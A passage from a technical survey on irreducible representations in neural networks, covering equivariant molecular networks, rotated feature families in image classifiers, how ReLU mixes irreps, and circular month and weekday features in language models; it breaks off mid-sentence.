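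The layer multiplies the harmonics by learned functions of the distance to the neighbour. Rotation does not change distances, so these functions can have any shape, and they contain most of the network's parameters. The layer must then combine the result with the neighbour's activations equivariantly, which requires a product of two irreps.

Two vectors u and v have nine products of the form uᵢvⱼ, which fill a 3 × 3 matrix. These nine numbers form a representation of the rotations, and it splits into three irreps. For u = (1, 2, 0) and v = (1, 1, 0), with semicolons between the rows, the matrix is

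[1, 1, 0; 2, 2, 0; 0, 0, 0] = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1] + [0, −½, 0; ½, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0] + [0, 1.5, 0; 1.5, 1, 0; 0, 0, −1].

The first term on the right is a third of the dot product times the identity matrix. The second contains the cross product, and the third is the symmetric part that remains. A quarter turn about the x-axis changes the vectors to (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 1), with the following effect.

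| Part | Dimension | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cross product | 3 | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Symmetric part: diagonal | 5, together with the entries below | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Symmetric part: xy, xz and yz entries | | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0 |

After a rotation, each part depends only on its own value before the rotation, not on the other two parts. The nine products therefore split into parts with 1, 3 and 5 components. If both vectors reverse direction, all nine products stay the same, so all three parts are even. The cross product is a pseudovector because an ordinary vector would change sign here. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this splitting of a 3 × 3 matrix as 1×0e + 1×1e + 1×2e.

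The product of irreps of degrees ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ splits in the same way, into one irrep of each degree from |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| to ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. The product of two irreps of degree 2, for example, has 25 = 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 dimensions. Clebsch–Gordan coefficients are the fixed numbers that pick out each part from the products. Physicists use them to combine the angular momenta of two particles, and the network looks them up instead of learning them.

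After adding up the contributions from all neighbours, the layer mixes copies of the same irrep. For example, it can replace the first vector with a weighted sum of all five vectors, but it must use the same weights for the x, y and z components. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map can only mix features in this way. An arbitrary linear map on the 50 numbers in the e3nn example has 2,500 weights, while an equivariant one has 7² + 3² + 5² + 5² = 108.

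Thomas and colleagues multiply the whole vector by a function of its length, which is a scalar, because applying a ReLU to each component would make the result depend on the choice of axes. The function acts as a gate that can shrink the vector or leave it unchanged. Later networks often control the gate with a separate learned scalar. Because each copy has its own gate, the network depends on a particular division into copies, even though symmetry alone would allow others.

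Each of these steps is equivariant, so the whole network is too. Thomas and colleagues trained such a network on eight shapes made of blocks, each in a single orientation. It then recognised all eight shapes, including two that are mirror images of each other, in any orientation.

The designer of such a network makes its activations form irreps and every operation between them respect the group's symmetry. The geometric and computational claims are therefore true by construction, but this is no evidence that training would produce irreps. The experiments can test whether this structure makes a network more accurate. Even a clear gain would only show that irreps are useful for problems with rotational symmetry, and a network without them might reach the same accuracy in another way.

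### How many degrees a network needs

A network that stops at a low degree can miss the shape of a molecule. In water, the two hydrogen atoms lie on the same side of the oxygen, so the unit vectors towards them sum to a vector along the molecule's axis. In carbon dioxide, the two oxygen atoms lie on opposite sides of the carbon, so the unit vectors towards them cancel, and the degree 1 sum is zero whatever the direction of the axis. The harmonics of degree 2 have the same values in opposite directions, so they do not cancel.

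| Neighbours of the central atom | Lowest degree above 0 at which they do not cancel |
|---|---|
| Two at an angle (water) | 1 |
| Two on opposite sides (carbon dioxide) | 2 |
| Four at the corners of a tetrahedron (methane) | 3 |
| Six at the corners of an octahedron | 4 |

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with MACE, a widely used equivariant network. MACE was trained to predict parts of the Hamiltonian for gold crystals whose atoms were slightly displaced from their regular positions. Each atom's surroundings were nearly octahedral, and the targets had degrees up to 6. Each network was trained on one 64-atom structure and tested on 99 others.

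MACE succeeded on targets up to the highest degree in its spherical harmonics. It can reach higher degrees by multiplying lower ones. This fitted the training structure, but on new structures it often did no better than predicting zero. At an exactly octahedral site, the activations of degrees 1 to 3 all vanish, so their products do too. Near such a site these activations are small, so the network needs large and rapidly changing coefficients, which are hard to learn. Typed irreps therefore help only if the designer includes enough of them.

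A straightforward Clebsch–Gordan product takes time proportional to the sixth power of the maximum degree, so doubling the degree multiplies the time by 64. *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs* (2023) notes that this limited most networks built with e3nn to a maximum degree of 1 or 2. For each pair of atoms, the paper's method uses the direction from one to the other as an axis. Only the rotations about this axis remain, as with the magnetic field. The irreps of these rotations are small, and most of the terms in the product disappear.

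Other comparisons favour higher degrees. According to the paper that introduced the *e3nn* library (2022), models with degrees above 1 learn from less data than models limited to scalars and vectors. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that raising the maximum degree of eSEN, an equivariant network, from 2 to 4 made its error fall faster with additional computation. This is good evidence for the higher irreps, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

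### Built-in and learned symmetry

A network with no built-in rotational symmetry can learn it from randomly rotated copies of the training data. Researchers have disagreed about whether it can match an equivariant network this way. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and non-equivariant transformers on a task about colliding rigid bodies. The equivariant ones needed less data, but the others caught up when they trained on rotated copies for long enough. When both kinds used the same amount of computation, the equivariant ones were still more accurate at every amount tested.

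Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, with a single pass through the data. For each type, the error was roughly proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation.

| Network | Geometric information in its activations | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No fixed types | 0.142 | 72% |
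| EGNN | Scalars and vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Irreps of degree 2 and above | 0.403 | 40% |

If these trends continued, eSEN's advantage would grow without limit. But the ranking does not simply follow the degree of the irreps. GemNet-OC stores only scalars, yet it improved faster than EGNN, which also has vectors. GemNet-OC can combine information about four atoms at once, so the four architectures differ in more than symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose a plain message-passing network as their unconstrained example because the transformers they tried were unstable. They describe their experiments as academic in scale.

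Larger unconstrained networks have done better. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, 2026) trained a version of the Point-Edge Transformer (PET) with 730 million parameters. PET uses attention between the lines that connect an atom to its neighbours and has no built-in rotational symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, a test of how well networks identify stable materials, the large version scored 0.924 against 0.925 for eSEN, and it predicted crystal vibrations more accurately. These scores come from averaging over several orientations, which made little difference for most of the measures.

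On SPICE, a collection of organic molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test and lower force errors on five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from the networks' speeds that the total computation was about the same.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, went further and trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on atomic coordinates. Its accuracy was competitive with that of an equivariant network trained with the same amount of computation. These results make it unlikely that all networks without built-in rotations improve as slowly as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network. Equivariance still saves data and training time, but it no longer seems necessary for the highest accuracy.

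PET does have other symmetries built in. It uses the positions of atoms relative to one another, so shifting the whole molecule makes no difference. The order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference either. Bigi and colleagues left only rotations to training because they estimate that about 20,000 orientations cover the rotations of an atom's surroundings finely enough. But an atom with 30 neighbours has 30! possible orderings, far too many to sample.

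PET learns symmetry only approximately, which can change the outcome of a simulation. In one crystal form of titanium, the forces on the atoms cancel by symmetry even though the form is unstable at low temperature. A simulation that starts from this form and uses an equivariant network stays there. With PET, small errors that break the symmetry were enough to push the simulated crystal towards a more stable form. Averaging PET's predictions over rotations and reflections delayed the change but did not prevent it.

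In theory, averaging a function over a few of a finite group's elements can remove most of the function's asymmetry. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, show that under mild conditions, exact symmetry requires a number of elements proportional to the size of the group, while approximate symmetry requires only a number proportional to its logarithm. In their example with 100 rotations of the plane, an average over five random ones looks nearly symmetric.

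### Irreps inside unconstrained networks

PET becomes nearly equivariant without typed activations, so it can be used to test whether training produces irreps that weren't built in. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the irrep content of each PET layer. They rotated and reflected a molecule in many ways, recorded how the activations changed, and used characters to split this dependence on orientation into irreps. This gives the share of the activations' average squared length that belongs to each degree.

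In an untrained PET, scalars dominated the output of the attention layers, although higher degrees were already present. For about the first 20 epochs, its force predictions were also mostly scalar, although forces are vectors. Then the share of degree 1 rose suddenly and became the largest. The degree-2 part that the network needed to predict stress, a symmetric matrix, appeared only around epoch 200. After training, low degrees still dominated the hidden layers, and higher degrees were present mainly in the activations for pairs of atoms. The pseudoscalar share was very small throughout.

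Domina and colleagues then chose two targets that require the missing irreps. One was a pseudoscalar, which changes sign when a molecule becomes its mirror image. PET made no progress on it for about 120 epochs. Then the pseudoscalar share grew in several layers at once and the error began to fall. The delay resembles grokking, except that the training error did not fall during it either. The other target was the degree-8 part of the electron density. The standard PET never learned it and predicted values close to zero. Adding spherical harmonics up to degree 4 or 8 to its inputs allowed it to learn this target, but adding them only up to degree 2 did not.

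These experiments show that the irrep content of the layers is related to what the network can learn. They are weaker evidence that its activation space contains irreps as subspaces. As with the Peter–Weyl theorem for finite groups, any reasonably well-behaved dependence on orientation splits into irreps, so the only informative result is that a few low degrees dominate. The measure also doesn't distinguish a whole irrep from part of one. Suppose a single neuron's value is the x-component of an arrow attached to the molecule. This value depends on orientation purely through degree 1, so the measure would be 100% for vectors, even though the neuron provides only one of the three dimensions the irrep needs in activation space.

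The outputs are better evidence. PET computes each component of a force as a linear function of its last layer. The three components rotate together almost as a vector should, with a typical symmetry error of 31% of the total error in the forces. The last layer must therefore contain three directions that together behave like an irrep of degree 1. However, training required this, because the target forces were vectors.

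Abbott and colleagues compared two versions of PET. In one, all parts of a prediction shared the same last-layer activations, and in the other, each irrep of the target had its own. With separate activations, each set contained more of the irrep it was used to predict, and the symmetry error was 13% to 25% lower for the larger networks. But the set for a pseudovector still consisted mostly of ordinary types, such as scalars and true vectors, which the final linear step had to filter out. Refitting that step to reduce the asymmetry lowered the error by only another 2% to 11%. PET separates its irreps only partly, whereas an e3nn network keeps them in separate blocks.

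A network can also learn to respond predictably to rotation without irreps. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) adds a training penalty for errors in a second network's predictions of how a molecule's activations change when the molecule rotates. The second network is nonlinear, so the change need not be a matrix multiplication. If it isn't, the rotations don't form a representation in the mathematical sense that could be split into irreps.

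For targets that do not change under rotation, the learned method may be simpler. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from 16 rotated copies of each. Its attention scores compare two points xᵢ and xⱼ through an expression of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, this is the dot product, which is also the scalar part of the Clebsch–Gordan product of two vectors. Attention depends only on differences between scores for the same point, so rotating the shape by R leaves it unchanged exactly when

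xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k. In three dimensions, if the points do not all lie in one plane and the condition holds for every rotation, Schur's lemma makes B a multiple of the identity. In the trained network, the attention changed very little when the researchers rotated new shapes, as this mechanism predicts. That does not prove that the network relies on dot products, but it shows that the network had turned the coordinates into nearly scalar quantities by the time it computed attention.

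In Kreiman and colleagues' transformer, attention also varied with a scalar, the distance r between two atoms. On average, it decreased roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones.

The irrep account can explain only part of what these networks represent, because scalars are prominent in them. A network probably stores chemical facts, such as an atom's element or charge, as scalars. Rotation leaves every direction in the scalar part of an activation space unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another. Something other than rotational symmetry must determine the units for these properties, and single directions remain as plausible as any other candidate.

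## Rotated features in image classifiers, and what ReLU does to irreps

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014, trained to classify photographs. It applies the same small arrays of weights, called filters, at every position in a picture, so shifting the picture shifts the activations. Its design does not build in a similar property for rotations, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many of its neurons detect the same pattern in different orientations.

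### Neurons that change places

The clearest family consists of ten curve detectors. If we rotate pictures that activate one of them, the other nine become active in turn. Suppose the ten are evenly spaced in orientation, and we list their activations at one point in the image. Rotating the image about that point by 36 degrees then shifts each activation to the next neuron. This is the seasons example with ten places, so the neurons carry the regular representation of a cyclic group.

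A line looks the same after half a turn, so the line detectors cover only 180 degrees. They correspond to the cosets of the subgroup generated by the half turn, and rotating the image still reorders them. Detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees. Another family of neurons responds to one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. For them, shifting the hue halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the image by half a turn.

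A rotation sends each of the ten curve detectors to its neighbour, so no single detector is an irrep. A Fourier transform over the ten detectors splits their space into irreps, namely a constant line, an alternating line and four planes (1 + 1 + 4 × 2 = 10). The constant part measures how much curve there is in any orientation, and the angle in the plane of frequency 1 gives the orientation. The geometric claim is true here, but only because any group action that permutes neurons splits into irreps. A defender of single directions can reply that the neurons are the natural features, since each has a clear meaning before any transform.

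The weights also follow the rotation. Curve detectors in one layer excite those with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. For four detectors at intervals of 90 degrees, we can idealise these weights as 1 for the same orientation, −1 for the opposite one and 0 for the other two. This ignores the weights' spatial pattern, which also rotates. The weight matrix is I − S², where S is the one-season shift, here a rotation by 90 degrees. S² leaves the constant and alternating lists unchanged, so the weight matrix sends both to zero. S² flips the sign of every list in the plane of u and v, so the weight matrix doubles those lists. These idealised weights therefore pass on only one irrep, the plane that encodes the direction of the curve.

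Other connections create or remove dependence on orientation. Detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture combine inputs that hardly depend on orientation. Their weights follow one pattern, rotated from neuron to neuron. Colour-contrast detectors feed neurons that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, whatever the orientation. These connections have the same pattern of weights, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

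Olah and colleagues chose especially clean neurons for their illustrations. Some families lack a rotated copy, and some copies have slightly different connections. To test their interpretation, they trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified images very badly, but it learned recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. This is some evidence that the families are real, although the researchers compared them only by eye.

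The symmetry also changes with depth. In InceptionV1's middle layers, rotated copies of a feature become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as a detector for left-facing dog snouts and one for right-facing snouts, become more common. Describing this network with irreps would therefore require different groups for different layers.

### Measuring symmetry that a network has learned

A single neuron can take part in several features, so a search through neurons may miss symmetric families. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, searched among learned directions instead. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations from one list of feature strengths. Gorton's version takes the activations at one point of an image in InceptionV1's fifth layer and predicts the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of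 the image (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). Each feature therefore has one strength and 32 directions, one for each version.

To compare two features, Gorton rearranged one feature's 32 directions in every way the group allows and kept the highest similarity. A map based on this measure had distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier identified by hand. The clusters from an ordinary sparse autoencoder were less distinct, though again the comparison was visual. The method also found the symmetry of individual features. The directions for a curve matched only after a full turn, while those for a line matched after half a turn.

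We can't tell from these results whether a curve feature uses one irrep or several. Its 16 rotated directions trace a closed path in activation space. If the path lay in a single plane of frequency 1, the similarity between two directions would be the cosine of the angle between the rotations. A more sharply peaked similarity would mean several frequencies contribute. Gorton cites evidence from earlier work that curve detectors form a continuous family, in which case the number ten depends partly on which neurons one looks at.

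Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, measured a simpler symmetry, the left-right flip, across whole networks. They start from a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that two networks trained on the same data usually differ mainly in the order of their neurons. If photographs are as likely to appear flipped as not, training is as likely to produce a given network as a copy with every filter flipped. If the conjecture holds, reordering the neurons should nearly turn one into the other. Every filter would then either be symmetric or have a mirrored counterpart.

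Bökman and Kahl therefore flipped all the filters of a trained network, reordered its neurons to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every filter has an exact flipped twin, the average is the original network. Otherwise, averaging blurs the filters and accuracy falls.

| Network and training | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|
| VGG11, without flipped training images | 5.0% |
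| VGG11, with flipped training images | 4.0% |
| VGG11, with a penalty when flipping changes the output | 0.2% |
| VGG11, with twins built in | 0.1% |
| ResNet50, older and newer standard training | 3.8% and 5.5% |
| ResNet50, older training with the penalty | 0.5% |
| ResNet50, four methods that train without labels | 8% to 17% |

Averaging two separately trained ResNet50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a standard network is much closer to its own mirror image than to another network. The penalty applies only to the output, yet it removed almost all the asymmetry inside the network. The results for the methods without labels are puzzling, because those methods also train networks to treat flipped images alike.

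However, a network can behave symmetrically without having symmetric layers. If an important pattern appears in both orientations in every image, the network needs to detect only one of them. Bökman and Kahl show that a small network can do better this way because it saves neurons.

Measurements of other architectures are harder to compare. Santos-Escriche and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained on transformed images became more equivariant than convolutional networks. But they warn that existing measures depend on ad hoc choices or suit only certain transformations.

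### Why ReLU needs coordinates that change places

Bökman and Kahl looked only for reorderings of neurons because few other transformations are compatible with ReLU. Let a and b be the activations of two mirrored twins. Flipping the image exchanges them, so the sum a + b stays the same and the difference a − b changes sign. The sum and the difference each span a one-dimensional irrep. If the difference is 1, flipping and then applying ReLU to it gives 0, while applying ReLU and then flipping gives −1, so ReLU is not equivariant on this irrep. ReLU is equivariant when applied to a and b separately, because exchanging two numbers and replacing negative ones with zero gives the same result in either order.

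An invertible matrix commutes with ReLU only if it reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. Gibson and colleagues give a geometric argument for this. ReLU leaves a vector unchanged exactly when none of its coordinates is negative. A matrix that commutes with ReLU must map the region of such vectors onto itself, so it can only permute and rescale the region's edges, which are the positive coordinate axes. For a finite group, a suitable choice of units removes the rescaling and leaves a permutation representation. The same holds for the smoother activation functions sigmoid and GELU.

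*A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) classifies all the continuous functions that a network could apply to each coordinate. Odd functions such as tanh, for which f(−x) = −f(x), also allow sign changes, so tanh would work on the difference a − b. For other nonlinear functions and finite groups, the paper proves that coordinates aligned with the irreps work only if every irrep is trivial. If a group permutes the coordinate axes of an irrep, the sum of all the vectors to which it sends one axis is nonzero and unchanged by the group. The line through this sum is invariant, so it must be the whole irrep, and the group acts trivially.

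Continuous rotations are even more restrictive. A permutation cannot change gradually, so if every rotation of a circle acts by permuting the neurons, every rotation must leave each neuron in place. A network with exact symmetry under these rotations and ReLU on each neuron can therefore contain only activations that stay the same under rotation. This is why the molecular networks with built-in irreps use gates instead of applying ReLU to each neuron.

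These theorems are the main mathematical objection to treating irreps as units of features. In a layer of ReLU neurons, the smallest part that can respond to a symmetry on its own is a family of neurons that the symmetry permutes, such as the ten curve detectors. The networks that learned permutation groups are consistent with this, since the group permuted the vectors that defined their neurons.

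### One frequency produces others

Within such a family, ReLU mixes the irreps. Imagine a neuron for every angle x around a circle, with the input cos x. The inputs contain only frequency 1, but the outputs are

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

ReLU(y) equals half of y plus half of |y|. When y is cos x, the first term keeps the original wave, and the second adds only even frequencies because |cos x| repeats every half turn. Gibson and colleagues compare these extra waves to the overtones of a guitar string. Apart from the constant, frequency 1 accounts for about 84% of the output's variance, frequency 2 for 15%, and all the others for less than 1%, so ReLU mixes frequencies only modestly when the input is a pure cosine.

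The seasons make the exchange between irreps explicit. The list pu + qv is (p, q, −p, −q), and ReLU turns it into

½(pu + qv) + ¼(|p| + |q|)(1, 1, 1, 1) + ¼(|p| − |q|)(1, −1, 1, −1).

For p = −1 and q = 8, ReLU turns the list (−1, 8, 1, −8) into (0, 8, 1, 0), which has a constant part of 2.25 and an alternating part of −1.75. A one-season shift exchanges |p| and |q|, so it preserves the constant part and reverses the sign of the alternating part, as equivariance requires.

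Schur's lemma would rule out both of these new parts if ReLU were linear. Its proof relies on the fact that the vectors an equivariant linear map sends to zero form an invariant subspace, as do the vectors it outputs. This need not hold for a piecewise linear map such as ReLU, because each linear piece applies in only one region of the plane and the shift carries one region to the next.

Schur's lemma is replaced by a weaker rule, which can allow maps from one irrep to another but not back. Gibson and colleagues prove that, for a finite group, a nonzero equivariant piecewise linear map from an irrep L to an irrep K exists exactly when every group element that acts as the identity on L also acts as the identity on K. One half of the proof follows directly from equivariance, since a group element that leaves the input unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. In the seasons example, such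 a map exists from the plane of u and v to the alternating line, but not from the line to the plane. A two-season shift leaves the alternating list unchanged but reverses every list in the plane, so no equivariant map can turn the alternating list into a nonzero list in the plane.

For eight neurons around a circle, ReLU connects the frequencies as follows.

| Frequency of the input | Frequencies in the output |
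|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 4 |
| 0 | 0 |

Gibson and colleagues describe this as a one-way flow from low to higher frequencies. More exactly, it runs towards patterns that repeat sooner. Frequencies 1 and 3 repeat only after all eight neurons, frequency 2 after four and frequency 4 after two. Frequency 3 feeds the lower frequency 2 because, with eight neurons, its overtone at 6 belongs to the same plane as 2.

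With other numbers of neurons, the influence between frequencies can run both ways. With ten neurons, for example, frequencies 2 and 4 both repeat every five neurons, and applying a ReLU to either one produces some of the other. If the number of neurons is an odd prime such as 7 or 113, only the constant pattern repeats before going through all the neurons, so a ReLU applied to any nonzero frequency produces some of every other. Symmetry alone therefore does not keep the frequencies apart after a ReLU in networks that add modulo a prime, and the separation has to come from the small size of the overtones and from the learned weights.

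### Continuous rotations behave differently

*Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (Aiello, August 2026) extends this theory from finite groups to compact ones. It covers every piecewise linear map, including those that don't act on each coordinate separately. For continuous rotations, nontrivial irreps cannot mix at all, which is almost the opposite of the conclusion for finite groups.

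A piecewise linear map from the plane of frequency 1 to the plane of frequency 2 must be zero if it respects every rotation of the circle. If the map had a kink at some point other than the origin, rotating that point would produce kinks all the way round a circle. But the kinks of a piecewise linear map lie on finitely many straight lines, which cannot contain a circle. The map therefore has no kinks and is linear, so by Schur's lemma, it is zero. Aiello proves more generally that piecewise linear maps that respect a group's symmetries can be nonlinear only on the part of the space that the group's continuous transformations leave fixed.

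The overtones of ReLU(cos x), which respect every rotation and include frequency 2, are consistent with this because that formula assumes infinitely many neurons, one for each angle. With eight neurons, the map from frequency 1 to frequency 2 has finitely many linear pieces and respects only eight rotations. Adding neurons brings the map closer to full symmetry, but no finite number makes the symmetry exact. InceptionV1's curve detectors can therefore mix frequencies only because their rotational symmetry is approximate or limited to certain angles. A designer who wants exact continuous symmetry and nontrivial irreps needs an operation that is not piecewise linear, such as a gate.

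### Regular and irreducible types in image networks

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, compared regular and irreducible features in image classifiers with built-in rotations. A network with regular features has one neuron for each of N rotations and applies ELU, a function similar to ReLU, to each neuron. A network with irreducible features has pairs of neurons that rotate as planes, and it rescales each pair according to its length (a norm-ReLU) or a learned gate. Weiler and Cesa trained 57 designs with about the same number of parameters on 12,000 handwritten digits. The table gives some of the results for randomly rotated digits.

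| Type | Nonlinearity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation | ELU | 2.87% |
| Regular, 4 rotations | ELU | 1.02% |
| Regular, 16 rotations | ELU | 0.82% |
| Irreps up to frequency 3 | Norm-ReLU | 1.38% |
| Irreps up to frequency 7 | Norm-ReLU | 1.51% |
| Irreps up to frequency 3 | Gates (best version) | 1.01% |

Weiler and Cesa conclude that the irreducible type was not competitive. Gates closed much of the gap, which suggests that the nonlinearity causes the weakness. However, the comparison does not isolate the nonlinearity's effect, because the irreducible networks also had to be equivariant to every rotation instead of 4 or 16, which restricts their weights more.

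Weiler and Cesa made a cleaner comparison using networks equivariant to both rotations and reflections. They built two versions with the same irreps in the same proportions but in different coordinates. In one, each block of coordinates held a single irrep. In the other, the coordinates formed pairs of parts that a reflection swaps, and the nonlinearity acted on each part separately. On rotated and mirrored digits, with norm-ReLUs and irreps up to frequency 3, the error was 3.42% in the irrep coordinates and 2.66% in the swapped ones. With the best gated versions, it was 2.21% and 1.96%. A list of irreps therefore doesn't fully describe what a layer computes.

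The same study supports Olah and colleagues' observation about depth. On upright digits, a network with symmetry under 16 rotations and their reflections in every layer had an error of 1.68%, compared with 0.82% for a network without this symmetry. Full symmetry makes it hard to tell a 6 from a 9. But small strokes appear in all orientations even when whole digits do not, and a network that had the symmetry only through its fifth layer did best, with an error of 0.68%.

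Later work has mostly kept to permuted neurons. *PDO-s3DCNNs* (2022), on networks for three-dimensional images, explains this preference partly by a proof from Finzi and colleagues that networks which only rescale their irreps cannot approximate every equivariant function. But *Leveraging SO(3)-steerable convolutions for pose-robust semantic segmentation in 3D medical data* (2023) still uses scalars, vectors and irreps of degree 2 to label the parts of medical scans. Three dimensions probably favour irreps more than two do. A full turn in the plane can be divided into any number of equal rotations, while the largest finite group of rotations in space that does not single out an axis has only 60 elements.

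### Irreps as a basis for the linear parts

The case for irreps starts with the linear part of each layer. Weiler and Cesa use irreps to construct all their networks, including those that use regular representations. They split the input and output of a convolution into irreps, find the allowed weights for each pair of irreps separately, and change back to the original coordinates. They point out that as long as a network only convolves, the choice of coordinates makes no difference, and only which irreps occur and how often matters. By Schur's lemma, equivariant weights also take their simplest form in the irrep basis.

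The ReLU theorems also apply only to the coordinates on which the ReLU acts. A network can represent a plane in just two dimensions of an embedding, where there is no ReLU. The next matrix can spread the plane over ten neurons, so that the first receives cos x, the second cos(x − 36°), and so on. Rotating the plane by 36° moves each input to the neighbouring neuron, as the theorems require, and a later matrix can map the outputs back to a plane. The circles in the embeddings for modular addition lie in planes of this kind.

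Gibson and colleagues add that the mixing inside the nonlinear part follows rules, which they chart in an interaction graph. The graph has a point for each irrep and an arrow wherever ReLU carries something from one to another. The number of separate maps needed to compute an irrep's part of the output equals the number of paths that end at that irrep. With eight neurons, frequency 1 needs one map however many layers there are, because no other frequency feeds it. The constant part needs 5 maps after one layer and 14 after two. Unfortunately, image classifiers depend on the constant part, which takes the most maps to trace, because their labels should not change under a symmetry.

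If a layer contains several copies of an irrep, the graph depends on how one divides their sum into copies. A graph with one vertex for each isotypic component avoids this problem, so the isotypic component is again the better-defined object. This defence keeps irreps as units for describing a ReLU network but gives up the claim that the network processes each one independently.

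## Months and weekdays in language models

Months and weekdays form cycles of twelve and seven, and language models learn them from ordinary text. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether irreps appear when neither a designer nor the training task calls for them, and whether a model computes with those irreps when it answers questions about dates. The closest studies used small open models, mainly GPT-2, Mistral 7B and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

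### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

If a model stores the weekdays in a plane, a sparse autoencoder should return several directions in that plane. Engels and colleagues used this to search for planes. They clustered directions in an autoencoder's dictionary that were at small angles to one another. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the shape of the resulting points.

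About 25,000 directions in GPT-2 were divided into 1,000 clusters. One cluster arranged the weekdays in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. In its circle of months, the word "winter" fell between December and January.

They inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by eye, and found no other feature clearly of this kind in Mistral. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

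Engels and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial points spread evenly around a circle. When the autoencoder had ten directions, it spread them around the circle at positions that depended on the random seed. The directions an autoencoder finds in such a plane are therefore arbitrary, which is a problem for treating each one as a separate feature.

### Statistical irreducibility and irreps

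To decide which clusters count as multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues needed a definition. For them, a feature f assigns a point in d dimensions to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
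- The points come from two distributions that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. A feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog is like this, because only one breed is active at a time.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so two scores measure how close each cluster comes. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates of a plane over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band across the plane. For GPT-2's weekdays, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. When the 1,000 clusters were ranked on both scores combined, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

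Statistical irreducibility can disagree with the group-theoretic kind. Suppose the four seasons are equally common and lie at the corners A, B, −A and −B of a square. The plane is an irrep of the seasonal shifts, but it is statistically reducible in both ways. The points are a mixture because spring and autumn lie on one line and summer and winter on another. They also have independent coordinates if we turn the axes by 45 degrees, since one coordinate then separates spring and winter from summer and autumn, and the other separates spring and summer from autumn and winter. A one-season shift exchanges these two coordinates, apart from a sign, so the group-theoretic definition keeps them together, but the statistical definition does not depend on shifts.

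A plane can also score well statistically without being an irrep. GPT-2's plane of years scored well, although years do not repeat and no cyclic group acts on them. As with the seasons, the plane of months is no longer an irrep if the only shift allowed is by six months, but its statistical scores stay the same.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues considered a definition closer to group theory. It starts from a subspace where swapping in the contents from another prompt always produces that prompt's answer. The definition then depends on whether the subspace splits into two parts that contribute separately. They relate this to irreps for tasks that multiply group elements. However, they describe the reducible case as a tensor product, whereas a reducible representation in the usual sense splits into a direct sum. They preferred the statistical definition because it needs no fixed set of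 prompts, but they acknowledge that it involves no interventions and so supports only a claim about geometry.

### Why text puts the months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to the text itself. They began with word embeddings, which simple algorithms learn from how often words appear near each other. If words i and j have probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ and appear together with probability Pᵢⱼ, these algorithms in effect work from the matrix

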